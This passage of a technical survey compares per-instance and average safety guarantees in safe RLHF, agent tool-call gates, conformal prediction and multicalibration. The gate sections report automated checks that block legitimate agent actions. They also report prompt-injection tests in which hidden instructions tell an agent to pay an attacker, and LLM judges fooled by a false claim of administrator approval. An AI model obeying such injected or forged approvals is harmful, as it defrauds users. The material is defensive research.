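The proposed remedy is to penalise only the positive part of each cost, max(C, 0). In the example, the violations are then 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 reveals the unsafe answer. Safe answers can no longer offset unsafe ones, so an average violation of zero would mean that almost every answer complies.

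This change also affects the penalty weight. The usual theory of multipliers assumes that some policy does better than the limit requires, but here none can, because the average violation is never below zero. Peng and colleagues instead use a weight λ that rises with the average violation and never falls. They prove that the penalised problem is equivalent to the instance-level one, but in the proof λ can grow without bound.

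In training, the method uses cost to sort each batch of answers into safe and unsafe. It optimises the safe answers only for helpfulness, and also penalises the cost of the unsafe ones. The researchers cap λ to keep it from growing too fast, so, as with a fixed penalty, a large enough gain in helpfulness can still outweigh the penalty on an unsafe answer.

They tested the method on two small open models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, against Safe RLHF and SACPO, another method that limits harm on average. The cost model scored answers to one set of test prompts, and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, judged the safety of answers to a largely different set.

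| Model | Training method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Answers within the limit | Answers safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None (starting model) | | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | Peng and colleagues | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None (starting model) | | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
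| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | Peng and colleagues | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Average costs don't show most of the new method's improvement over Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B. The averages are similar, −12.50 for Safe RLHF and −13.85 for the new method, but the share of answers that exceed the limit falls from 9.42% to 3.92%.

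Even with the new method, about 4% of Alpaca-7B's answers and more than 8% of Llama3.2-3B's fail. At Alpaca-7B's rate, a million similar prompts would produce about 39,000 failures. Training with an objective that refers to every case therefore doesn't guarantee that every case will meet it. The true failure rates may also be higher, because the cost model that scored the answers was the one used in training. GPT-4 judged 28% of the answers from the best Alpaca-7B model to be unsafe.

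### What later methods certify

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) also penalises only the positive part of a cost, but takes the average first. With a limit of b, its penalty is λ · max(E[C] − b, 0), whereas Peng and colleagues use λ · E[max(C, 0)]. If two equally likely answers have costs of −10 and +5 and the limit is zero, the first penalty is zero because the safe answer offsets the unsafe one, while the second is 2.5λ because it counts only the unsafe answer.

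Under their theorem, a model that maximises reward minus this penalty has an average cost of at most b + ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. A model that meets the limit has no penalty, and if rewards are never negative, breaking the limit can add at most R to the reward. The best model's penalty is therefore at most R, so it exceeds the limit by at most R/λ. With rewards between 0 and 10, a λ of 100 keeps the excess to at most 0.1.

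The method therefore certifies only the average cost, and only for a model that training has fully optimised. In practice, the researchers use a moderate λ and do not calculate R. They state that the method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)" and argue that a worst-case limit would make training brittle. They also describe per-instance guarantees as essential against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), but their theorem does not provide such a guarantee.

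Their criticism of Safe RLHF's cost model is relevant to any limit on cost. The model learns partly from comparisons, so it can give a harmless answer a positive cost if annotators judged another answer safer. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In one example, a user asks how a character in a book could pick a lock, and the answer suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model scores this answer as unsafe.

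Pandit and colleagues train their cost model on the labels alone, and it agrees with human judgments about 92% of the time. Its costs run from 0 to 1. This limits safety compensation, in which low-cost answers offset high-cost ones in the average, because no answer can have a negative cost. If the average cost is at most 0.1, then at most 20% of answers can have a cost of 0.5 or more, by Markov's inequality. But one answer with a cost of 0.95 would still be allowed alongside nine with a cost of 0, because the average would be 0.095.

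*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the limit on the average and adds a statistical test of whether the model meets it.

Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and selects among its answers. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) have the model write several answers to a prompt and return the one with the highest reward − λ · cost. In their theoretical model, the average cost never rises as λ increases, so they can find the right λ with a quick search on a small set of prompts. The limit again applies only to the average cost. If the same score is instead used to guide an answer while the model is writing it, the method is a heuristic and may miss even the average limit.

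The researchers arrived at a λ of 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. Suppose that model writes one answer with a reward of 8 and a cost of +5, and another with a reward of 3 and a cost of −1. The first scores 8 − 0.6 × 5 = 5 and the second scores 3 − 0.6 × (−1) = 3.6, so the method returns the unsafe answer even though a safe one is available. A developer could instead discard every answer with a positive cost, return the best of the rest, and refuse if none remained. That would provide an instance-level guarantee about the cost model's scores, but not about actual harm.

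*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) similarly aims to produce safe answers with a probability approaching one. It steers the answer with a critic, a model that estimates how harmful the rest of the answer will be from what the language model has written so far. In practice, the method too depends on the accuracy of the scores.

### Checking each action before it happens

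A separate component can enforce a rule even if the system has not learned to follow it. A shield checks each action the system proposes and replaces any that would break the rule. A mask removes the forbidden actions before the system chooses. Suppose an insulin pump limited to 10 units an hour has already delivered 8 in the current hour, and its model proposes 4 more. A shield would cut the dose to 2, while a mask would have limited the model's options to doses of up to 2. Either way, the pump stays within the limit however poor its model is.

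This works only for rules that software can check in time. Ray proves that when actions are irreversible, a component that approves or blocks them in advance can enforce a rule only if every breach can be recognised as soon as it happens. An assistant that handles payments can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient by keeping a running total, but it cannot enforce a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, because nobody knows when the payment is made whether the confirmation will come. Blocking the payment would also stop customers who were going to confirm. A ban on emailing personal information to strangers is difficult for another reason, since software has to judge whether a text contains such information and will sometimes be wrong.

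The shield also needs a correct model of what an action will do. Counting units of insulin is easy, but if the rule is that the patient's blood sugar must never fall below a certain level, the shield has to predict how the patient will respond to each dose. If its predictions are wrong, it will approve dangerous doses.

Finally, a safe action must always be available, such as a chatbot's refusal to answer. Ray's proof assumes that blocking an action does no harm. That is reasonable for many payments and emails, but not for an insulin pump, because blocking a dose can seriously harm a patient who depends on it.

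Wagener and colleagues use a complete backup policy to supply the safe action. During training, the backup takes over whenever the learning system proposes an action much riskier than the backup's own. The learning algorithm treats each takeover as the end of the run and adds a penalty, so the system learns to avoid such proposals and can eventually work without the backup. They prove that the final policy is as safe as the backup, apart from an error that depends on how well training went. If the backup fails 1% of the time, the final policy may fail 1% of the time plus that error.

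The system loses some reward, in proportion to how often the best policy would have triggered a takeover. Suppose each step earns a reward of at most 1 and counts for 1% less than the step before, so the total reward is at most 100. If the best policy has a 1% chance of triggering a takeover, the system loses at most 2, plus the training error.

### Fixed rules for AI agents

AI agents are language models that act through software tools, for example by changing a booking. A gate is a check that allows or blocks each of an agent's tool calls before it takes effect. Researchers have built many such checks since 2025.

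In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested gates on the simulated airline help desk in τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The simulated booking software carries out any correctly formatted request, even one the airline's policy forbids, such as cancelling an ineligible ticket. With an inexpensive model as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message.

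The researchers wrote four gates, which cover cancellations, baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent has not read. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a repeat with new random seeds. Most of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. The gates added little in a simulated shop whose software already enforced its own rules, so an operator who controls the tools may do better to build the checks into them.

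If a gate crashes, the call goes through. The researchers chose this to avoid accidentally blocking legitimate work, but it weakens the guarantee, because the rule holds for every call only as long as the gate never fails.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates the writing of gates, which takes time by hand. A language model reads a written policy and proposes rules, ordinary software checks them, and the gate then enforces them without a language model. Many of the proposed rules were unusable at first. One policy clause required agents to authenticate the customer before any action, and the model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. The software repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for the airline and 13% for the shop because of structural defects.

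Some wrong rules pass these checks. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. In a replay of recorded tasks that an agent had completed successfully without gates, the rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

With the final rules, the share of database changes that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). In the shop, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The researchers counted violations using handwritten rules that were separate from the gate. The size of the improvement depends partly on how the policy is read. If a customer's single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the airline figure without the gate is 36.8% instead of 66.3%.

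Most of the remaining violations came from gaps in the rules. Of the 40 in the shop, 21 broke two clauses for which the gate had no rule. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system, notes that a rule set can give the same answer every time and still be incorrect or incomplete. A gate's instance-level guarantee applies to the rules as coded. It doesn't establish how much of the written policy those rules cover, which is itself a rate.

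*AgentSpec* (2025) lets users write the conditions for its rules or have a language model generate them. Yu and colleagues report that the generated rules for robots and similar agents had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so they were seldom wrong when they flagged an action but missed about 29% of the actions they should have flagged.

### The cost in blocked legitimate actions

Blocking an action can help an agent if that action would have ruined the task. In the airline tasks in *NOMOS*, the gate refused 226 changes, and the agent made only a third as many changes as it did without the gate. Yet it completed 47.6% of tasks in a single attempt, compared with 39.2% without the gate. That difference could be due to chance, but there was a statistically significant gain in the tasks that the agent completed every time in two, three or four attempts. In the shop tasks, the single-attempt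 rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could also be due to chance.

The drawback is clearer when legitimate requests look like attacks. AgentDojo, a security test for agents, hides instructions, such as an order to send money to an attacker, in material the agent reads. Yu and colleagues ran its banking tasks with their gate and with Progent, which uses a language model to write new permissions for each task.

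| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| *NOMOS* gate | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

The gate allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or has paid before. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a file, and the account number appears only in that file, the gate refuses. The rule cannot distinguish that account number from one an attacker has hidden in a document. Progent's permissions come from the user's request, so they cannot exclude the attacker when the request does not name the recipient. *Sapien* (2026) also generates a policy for each task and returns refusals to the agent, which can then correct itself without asking the user.

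The gate's 0% figure counts only attacks that achieved their stated goal. In 8 of 288 runs, the agent still sent a payment that the attacker had prompted, but to someone the user had paid before. The gate let these payments through because the policy allowed them.

In a workplace chat setting, preventing attacks reduced the completion of ordinary tasks much more. One of the compiled rules looked for a "recipient" field that some of the tools did not have, so it never blocked anything for those tools, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. Yu and colleagues replaced it with a broader rule that checked every target of an action. No attacks succeeded after that, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

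When a rule needs judgment, the gate has to trade missed violations against false alarms. Ray tested 23 language models as judges on 97 legitimate instructions and 35 harmful ones, and set each judge's threshold to limit the share of harmful instructions it missed. With a target of 5%, the only threshold that qualified blocked everything. The small sample alone explains this, because each threshold was set using 17 or 18 harmful examples, and with so few the method cannot certify a miss rate below about 5.3% even if a judge catches all of them. With a target of 10%, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the legitimate ones.

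Judges are also easy to mislead. When Ray added a short false statement that an administrator had already approved the request, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in this test.

Ray then placed two judges in front of a working agent for 949 runs each. The stricter one blocked 78% of the agent's calls. It cut successful attacks from 4.7% of runs to 0.4%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 25.4% to 18.0%. The more lenient judge blocked 12% of calls and left task completion almost unchanged, at 24.3%. Successful attacks fell to 3.2% of runs, but that reduction could have been due to chance.

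A developer cannot reliably predict such results by applying a gate to old records, because an agent behaves differently after a refusal. In another comparison of 389 matched runs, the stricter judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 other attacks succeeded only with it.

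## Stating how reliable a prediction is for one person

Many decisions depend on a prediction, such as how a patient will respond to a drug or whether an applicant will repay a loan. Giving a range instead of a single number can show how far off a prediction might be. For example, a doctor might tell a patient to expect a drug to lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg (millimetres of mercury). The coverage of such ranges is the probability that they contain the true outcome.

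Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, turns the predictions of any model into ranges that contain the true outcome at a stated rate. It requires no assumptions about how outcomes are distributed or how good the model is.

### How split conformal prediction works

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps, which Sun (2022) describes in *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*:

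1. Divide past cases at random into a training set and a held-out set, and fit a model to the training set.
2. Use the model to predict the outcome of each held-out case, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. If there are n of them and the target coverage is 1 − α, take the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For each new case, add that error to the model's prediction to get the top of the range, and subtract it to get the bottom.

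Suppose a clinic holds out nine past patients and wants 80% coverage. The model's errors, in mmHg, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 14. Since 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, the margin is the eighth-smallest error, 9. If the model predicts a drop of 12 for a new patient, the range is 3 to 21.

This works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, the new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the range contains the outcome. A poor model makes the errors larger and the ranges wider, but it does not reduce the coverage.

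The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the ten patients is equally likely. If the clinic starts treating sicker patients, whose outcomes are harder to predict, new errors will tend to be larger than the old ones and coverage will fall.

A higher target takes more data. For 95% coverage, the clinic would need the tenth-smallest error, but it has only nine, so the margin would be infinite. A finite margin requires at least 19 held-out patients, and with exactly 19 the clinic has to use the largest error.

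The stated coverage also averages over which patients the clinic happens to hold out. A clinic usually sets its margin once, and if the held-out patients were unusually easy to predict, every later range will be too narrow. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a limit on this risk. With 1,000 held-out cases and a target of 95%, coverage for future patients has at least a 95% chance of being 91% or more.

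### Coverage on average and coverage for one person

Let X be the features of a new patient, such as age and symptoms, Y the patient's outcome, and C(X) the range. Coverage can then mean two things:

Marginal coverage: P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Conditional coverage: P(Y ∈ C(X) ∣ X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

Split conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, which is an average over everyone who might come to the clinic. If a range that misses the outcome has a loss of 1 and any other range has a loss of 0, marginal coverage is an aggregate constraint that keeps the expected loss at or below α. Conditional coverage must hold separately for each set of feature values, but it is still a rate, because up to 5% of people with the same features may have outcomes outside the range.

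*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) describes a clinic whose ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but never for patients under 25. This can happen if 50 of 1,000 patients are under 25 and the ranges are right for the other 950. Vovk gives a milder example, with an error rate of 10% for men and 0% for women, and observes that both groups could object to a stated rate of 5%.

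Choosing the smallest ranges can create such gaps. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example in which a feature is unrelated to the outcome and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 90% coverage, everyone should get the same range, from −1.64 to 1.64. But on a plot of the feature against the outcome, the smallest area that contains 90% of people is a circle with a radius of about 2.15. If the developer uses that circle to set the ranges, the 3% of people whose feature value lies beyond it get an empty range, which never contains the outcome, while those with a feature value of 0 get 97% coverage.

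Marginal coverage limits how low coverage can be for most people. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, applies Markov's inequality to each person's probability of a miss. If overall coverage is 95%, at least 90% of people have coverage of 50% or more. This minimum is higher if coverage varies little from person to person. On four public data sets, Colombo estimated the variance of coverage at between 0.007 and 0.015. A variance of 0.01 would mean that at least 90% of people have coverage of 65% or more. However, the estimate depends on comparing each case with its nearest neighbours, and its error has no guaranteed limit without further assumptions.

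### Why coverage for every person is out of reach

Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution. If the features are continuous, like an exact blood measurement, any method with that guarantee produces ranges of infinite expected length from any finite amount of data.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, give a short proof that compares two populations. In the ordinary population, people with exactly the same feature values as a given patient respond much like people with nearly the same values. The altered population is identical except that people with exactly those values could have any response. A sample has zero probability of including anyone with exactly those values, so data from the two populations look the same, and the method has to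 treat them alike. In the altered population, only an enormous range would be right 95% of the time for those people, so the method must give an enormous range in the ordinary population too.

Outcomes on a limited scale are hardly better. If the scale is 100 units wide and the target is 95%, the expected length of the range is at least 95 units. A method that ignored the data and reported the whole scale 95% of the time and an empty range otherwise would do equally well. For yes-or-no outcomes, Vovk shows that each answer must be in the prediction at least 95% of the time, so a lender's prediction would have to be "will repay or will default" at least 90% of the time.

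The result does not apply to feature values that recur. A clinic that records only sex and age in years can calculate a margin from past patients of the same sex and age, if it has enough of them. But 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, so many patients would have no exact match.

### Covering every large group

Suppose the clinic wants 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of its patients and accepts having no guarantee for smaller groups. Barber and colleagues show that 99.5% coverage overall is enough. Ranges are then wrong for at most 0.5% of patients, and even if all of those patients were in one group with a 10% share, that group's miss rate would be 0.5% / 10% = 5%. In general, if α is the permitted miss rate and δ is the smallest share to protect, the overall miss rate must be at most α × δ.

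They also prove that with continuous features no method can give meaningfully shorter ranges on average. "Every group" includes groups that nobody would think of. Since no two patients have the same features, some set of feature values matches only the patients with the most extreme outcomes, and the ranges have to be right for 95% of them too.

The width of such ranges depends on how the errors are distributed, though Barber and colleagues describe them as extremely wide. If the errors follow a normal distribution, raising coverage from 95% to 99.5% makes the ranges 43% wider, which some clinics could accept. The increase is larger if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. The clinic also needs at least 199 held-out patients instead of 19. To protect every group with a 1% share, it would need 99.95% coverage and at least 1,999 held-out patients.

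### Naming the groups in advance

The clinic can guarantee coverage for particular groups more easily if it lists them before looking at the held-out errors. If the groups don't overlap, it can use Vovk's method, which calculates a separate margin for each group from that group's errors. Patients under 25 then get wider ranges if their outcomes are harder to predict. For 95% coverage, each group needs at least 19 held-out patients. Because coverage is at least 95% in every group, overall coverage stays at least 95% if the group sizes change, as long as the patients within each group remain similar to earlier ones.

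For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues in effect give each person the widest margin of any group they belong to. If the margin is 9 for men and 13 for under-25s, a man of 22 gets 13. This can make ranges much wider than necessary. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, instead fit a single rule that sets the margin according to all of a person's groups together. They prove that for each group G:

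1 − α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + k/[(n + 1) · P(G)]

Here k is the number of groups, n is the number of held-out cases and P(G) is the group's share of the population. With 20 groups and 10,000 held-out cases, coverage for a group with a 5% share is between 95% and 99%. With 1,000 cases, the upper limit is above 100%, so the formula no longer rules out needlessly wide ranges. A randomized version achieves exactly 95% coverage, but a person's range depends partly on a random draw.

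Groups can also depend on the outcome. A lender could require its predictions to include the right answer for 95% of the people who repay and 95% of those who default, much as equalized odds limits both kinds of error. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to overlapping groups that depend on features and outcomes together. Multicalibration is a related requirement for predicted probabilities. In every version, the guarantee holds only for the listed groups, so a guarantee for under-25s does not cover under-25s with kidney disease unless the clinic has listed them too.

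### Relying on assumptions about outcomes

The impossibility proof depends on a population in which one exact set of feature values behaves unlike everything around it. A clinic can promise more if it is willing to assume that its population is not like this. Tibshirani and colleagues cite the textbook ranges for linear regression as an example. These ranges have exactly 95% coverage at every set of feature values if the expected outcome is a weighted sum of the features and individual outcomes vary around it according to a normal distribution with the same spread for everyone.

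A weaker assumption is smoothness, meaning that people with similar features have similar chances of each outcome. The clinic can then calculate the margin from the patients most like the new one. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) bounds the conditional coverage of a method of this kind. Lei and Wasserman divide the feature values into small bins. Their method guarantees coverage within each bin for any amount of data, and under smoothness conditions it approaches conditional coverage as the data grow and the bins shrink.

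The approach can be very slow. In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026), the error in conditional coverage shrinks at the rate

(log n / n)^(s/(2s + d))

where n is the number of held-out cases, d is the number of features, and s measures how smooth the relationship is. If s is 1 and there is one feature, halving the error takes roughly eight times as many cases. With ten features, it takes about 4,000 times as many. The paper keeps marginal coverage as its main framework, partly because marginal coverage also works with many features.

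If the model has the wrong form, coverage at particular feature values can stay far from the target however many cases the developer collects, even when marginal coverage is correct. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) gives the example of a straight line fitted to a wave-shaped relationship.

Many developers make the margin depend on how difficult a case looks. One common method, which Sun describes, divides each held-out error by an estimate of the model's uncertainty for that case. If the scaled margin is 1.5, a patient with an estimate of 2 gets a margin of 3, and a patient with an estimate of 6 gets a margin of 9. This can make coverage more even, but only the marginal guarantee is certain, because the uncertainty estimates may be wrong. According to *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026), the practical aim is to keep marginal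 coverage while getting close to conditional coverage.

### Limiting the typical miss rate among similar people

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, propose a target that needs no assumptions about the distribution and is stricter than an average. Let m be the miss rate in a neighbourhood, which is a set of people with similar features. Instead of limiting the average of m over randomly chosen neighbourhoods, they limit its root mean square:

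√E[m²] ≤ α

Squaring gives high miss rates more weight. Suppose the miss rate is 0% in half of the neighbourhoods and 20% in the other half. The average meets a 10% target exactly, but the root mean square is √(0.5 × 0.2²), or about 14%, which is above the target.

A clinic sees only one outcome for each patient, so it can't observe anyone's personal miss rate. Lee and Ren's method therefore pairs held-out people who fall in the same randomly drawn neighbourhood. If the miss rate there is m, the chance that both ranges miss is m². The method uses the smallest margin at which the share of pairs with two misses, after a small correction, is at most α².

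With a target miss rate of 10%, at least 75% of the neighbourhoods have coverage above 80%. A limit on the average alone would guarantee this for only 50% of them, and a version that uses cubes instead of squares would guarantee it for 87.5%. The developer cannot tell from any of these versions which neighbourhoods have poor coverage. The developer also has to decide what counts as similar and how large a neighbourhood is, and these choices are as open to dispute as the similarity metric in individual fairness.

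### What a doctor or lender may say

The table shows what a doctor could tell a 22-year-old patient under each guarantee. The target is 95% in every row except the last, where it is 90%.

| Guarantee | What the doctor may say |
|---|---|
| Marginal coverage | "Our ranges are right for 95% of our patients. The figure for people like you could be much lower." |
| Coverage for named groups | "Our ranges are right for 95% of our patients under 25." |
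| Coverage for every group with at least a 10% share | "If a group you belong to includes at least a tenth of our patients, our ranges are right for at least 95% of that group." |
| Conditional coverage under a linear model | "If our assumptions about how patients respond are correct, our ranges are right for 95% of people with exactly your features." |
| Limit on the root mean square | "In at least three-quarters of the groups of similar people we might draw, our ranges are right for 80% or more. I don't know whether that is true of people like you." |

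A lender could make the same statements to an applicant about a prediction of income or losses. Without assumptions, neither can say that the predicted range has a 95% chance of containing the true value for someone with exactly this person's features.

Coverage may also be lower among people whose predictions lead to action. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug only when the whole range lies above 5 mmHg, which is true of 200 patients in 1,000. If the ranges are wrong for 50 of the 1,000, all 50 could be among those 200, and coverage among patients who get the drug would be 75%. Gibbs and colleagues describe the same danger in drug development, where ranges for how strongly compounds bind to their target can have the right coverage overall but understate the uncertainty for the most promising compounds. The clinic can guard against this by including patients with a high predicted benefit among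 its named groups.

A decision may require a probability rather than a range. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the relationship between coverage guarantees and decision makers' goals as "murky" in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. A lender that weighs the interest on a loan against the loss from a default needs to know the probability of repayment. An applicant with a 60% chance of repaying and one with a 90% chance could both get the prediction "will repay or will default", although only the second might be worth the risk.

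## Strengthening an average: subgroups, every run and the worst cases

A rule-writer who can't get a guarantee for every decision can still get a stronger one than a limit on a single average over everybody. A rule can limit the average in each of many subgroups, over all the decisions about one person, in each run of the system, or among the worst few percent of cases. Each of these has a drawback, usually that it needs more data or reduces accuracy.

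### Subgroups that a check of each attribute misses

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants: 250 black men, 250 black women, 250 white men and 250 white women. It approves every black man and every white woman, and refuses everyone else.

| Approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

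A lender can approve loans at equal rates across sexes and across races, with a four-fifths ratio of 1.0 in both comparisons, and still reject every black woman. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give this example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* and found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

Their remedy is to require roughly equal rates across a large family of subgroups, such as every combination of the protected attributes. As with calibration, the family can't include every possible set of people, since one set would contain only the model's mistakes. For approval rates, each subgroup in the family must satisfy:

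(subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ γ

In the example, black women are 25% of applicants and their approval rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so the left side is 0.125. With a limit of γ = 0.01, the approval rate of a subgroup with a 25% share could differ from the overall rate by at most 4 points. The maximum difference would be 20 points for a subgroup with a 5% share and 100 points, which is no limit, for one with a 1% share. Weighting by share makes it possible to check the requirement with a reasonable amount of data, but it gives the smallest subgroups almost no protection.

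With 20 yes-or-no attributes, each of which a subgroup may require, exclude or ignore, there are about 3.5 billion subgroups, so checking them one at a time is impractical. The auditor instead treats finding the worst subgroup as a prediction problem, and trains a second model to predict the lender's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If race and sex together help to predict the decisions, the lender must be treating some combination differently. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast method can find an unfair subgroup in every case where one exists. Ordinary learning methods often succeed in practice, but an audit that finds no unfair subgroup may have missed one.

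To train a fair model, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms, a learner and an auditor:

1. The learner trains a classifier that minimises errors plus the average of the penalties the auditor has set so far.
2. The auditor examines a random mix of all the classifiers so far and looks for the subgroup with the largest violation. If the violation exceeds γ, the auditor sets a penalty on it.
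3. After many rounds, the finished system picks one of the classifiers at random for each decision.

Agarwal and colleagues' method of rising penalties is based on the same game but keeps a separate weight for each group, which becomes impractical with billions of groups.

They tested the method on records of 1,994 US communities. The model predicted which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime, and the auditor could define subgroups by any weighted combination of 18 attributes, mostly racial statistics. The limit applied to false positives, meaning low-crime communities that the model labelled high-crime. The results ranged from an error rate of 12% with an unfairness of 0.025 to an error rate of 21% with no unfairness that the auditor could find. A model that labelled every community low-crime would have been wrong about 30% of the time. An unfairness of 0.025 could mean, for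 example, that a subgroup's low-crime communities make up a tenth of all communities and its false positive rate differs from the overall rate by 25 percentage points. The researchers measured these results on the training data, so results on new communities could be worse.

### Multicalibration and its update step

Suppose 30% of a disadvantaged group would repay a loan, and a bank gives every member a score of 0.3. The scores are calibrated for the group, but members who are very likely to repay lose out. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration to prevent this. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated on every subgroup in a chosen family, including overlapping ones. Coverage for named groups is the corresponding guarantee for prediction ranges.

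The algorithm starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone and sorts predictions into narrow bins. It then looks for a subgroup and bin in which the average prediction differs from the average outcome by more than the tolerance, and shifts every prediction there by the difference. It repeats this until no such gaps remain.

Suppose 200 applicants in the group have a prediction of 0.3, and 60 of them repay. The family includes people with regular savings, who make up 50 of the 200, and 35 of these 50 repay. Their repayment rate is 70%, so the algorithm raises their predictions by 0.4. Of the 150 people still at 0.3, only 25 repay, or 17%, so the algorithm lowers their predictions by 0.13.

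The process ends because each shift makes the predictions more accurate. Shifting the predictions for a set of people by the exact difference Δ reduces the average squared error by Δ² times the set's share of the population. If the 50 savers are 5% of the population, their shift reduces it by 0.4² × 0.05 = 0.008. The squared error can't fall below zero, so there can only be a limited number of shifts above a given size.

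Multicalibration conflicts with accuracy much less than most fairness constraints do. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any existing model and a tolerance of α, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose average squared error exceeds the model's by less than 6α. This bound is weak unless α is very small. With α = 0.01, it allows an increase of up to 0.06, while predicting 0.5 for everyone gives an average squared error of at most 0.25.

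Whether a regulator should prefer multicalibration to equal error rates depends on why base rates differ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a genetic test for Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Equal false positive rates would require understating the risk for Ashkenazi patients. Multicalibration would require accurate predictions for both populations, and would rule out predictions based on ancestry alone if the data identified people at higher or lower risk. But multicalibration takes the recorded outcomes as given, so in lending it would reproduce any difference in repayment that past discrimination caused.

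### How the data run out

Ten yes-or-no attributes can be combined in 1,024 ways, so a developer with 10,000 records has about ten for each combination if they are evenly spread. If the true repayment rate for a combination is 50%, the rate observed in ten records will be off by 20 percentage points or more about a third of the time. An algorithm that corrected every such difference would mostly be fitting noise.

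The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, but it grows much faster as the target error ε shrinks. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) calculates that the original algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to about 1/ε⁷, and that later randomized algorithms need about 1/ε⁴. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), about 1/ε³ is now known to be both sufficient and necessary. Halving the error therefore took about 128 times as much data with the original 2018 algorithm and 16 times with the later ones, and now takes about 8 times.

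Like measures of subgroup fairness, measures of multicalibration error usually give small groups little weight. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) warns that a small combination of subgroup and bin can have a small absolute error even when its members' predictions are far off. If predictions for 1% of the population are 40 percentage points too low, they contribute only 0.004 to an error measured this way. A rule that limits multicalibration error should state whether the error is weighted by group size and what the smallest protected group is.

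Published tests cover far fewer subgroups than the theory allows. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a leading method was tested on at most three attributes, which gave 14 to 28 intersections. It also notes that the usual guarantees cover only subgroups that somebody listed or the auditing step flagged. The paper proposes checking every subgroup in the data against a statistical estimate that accounts for small subgroup sizes.

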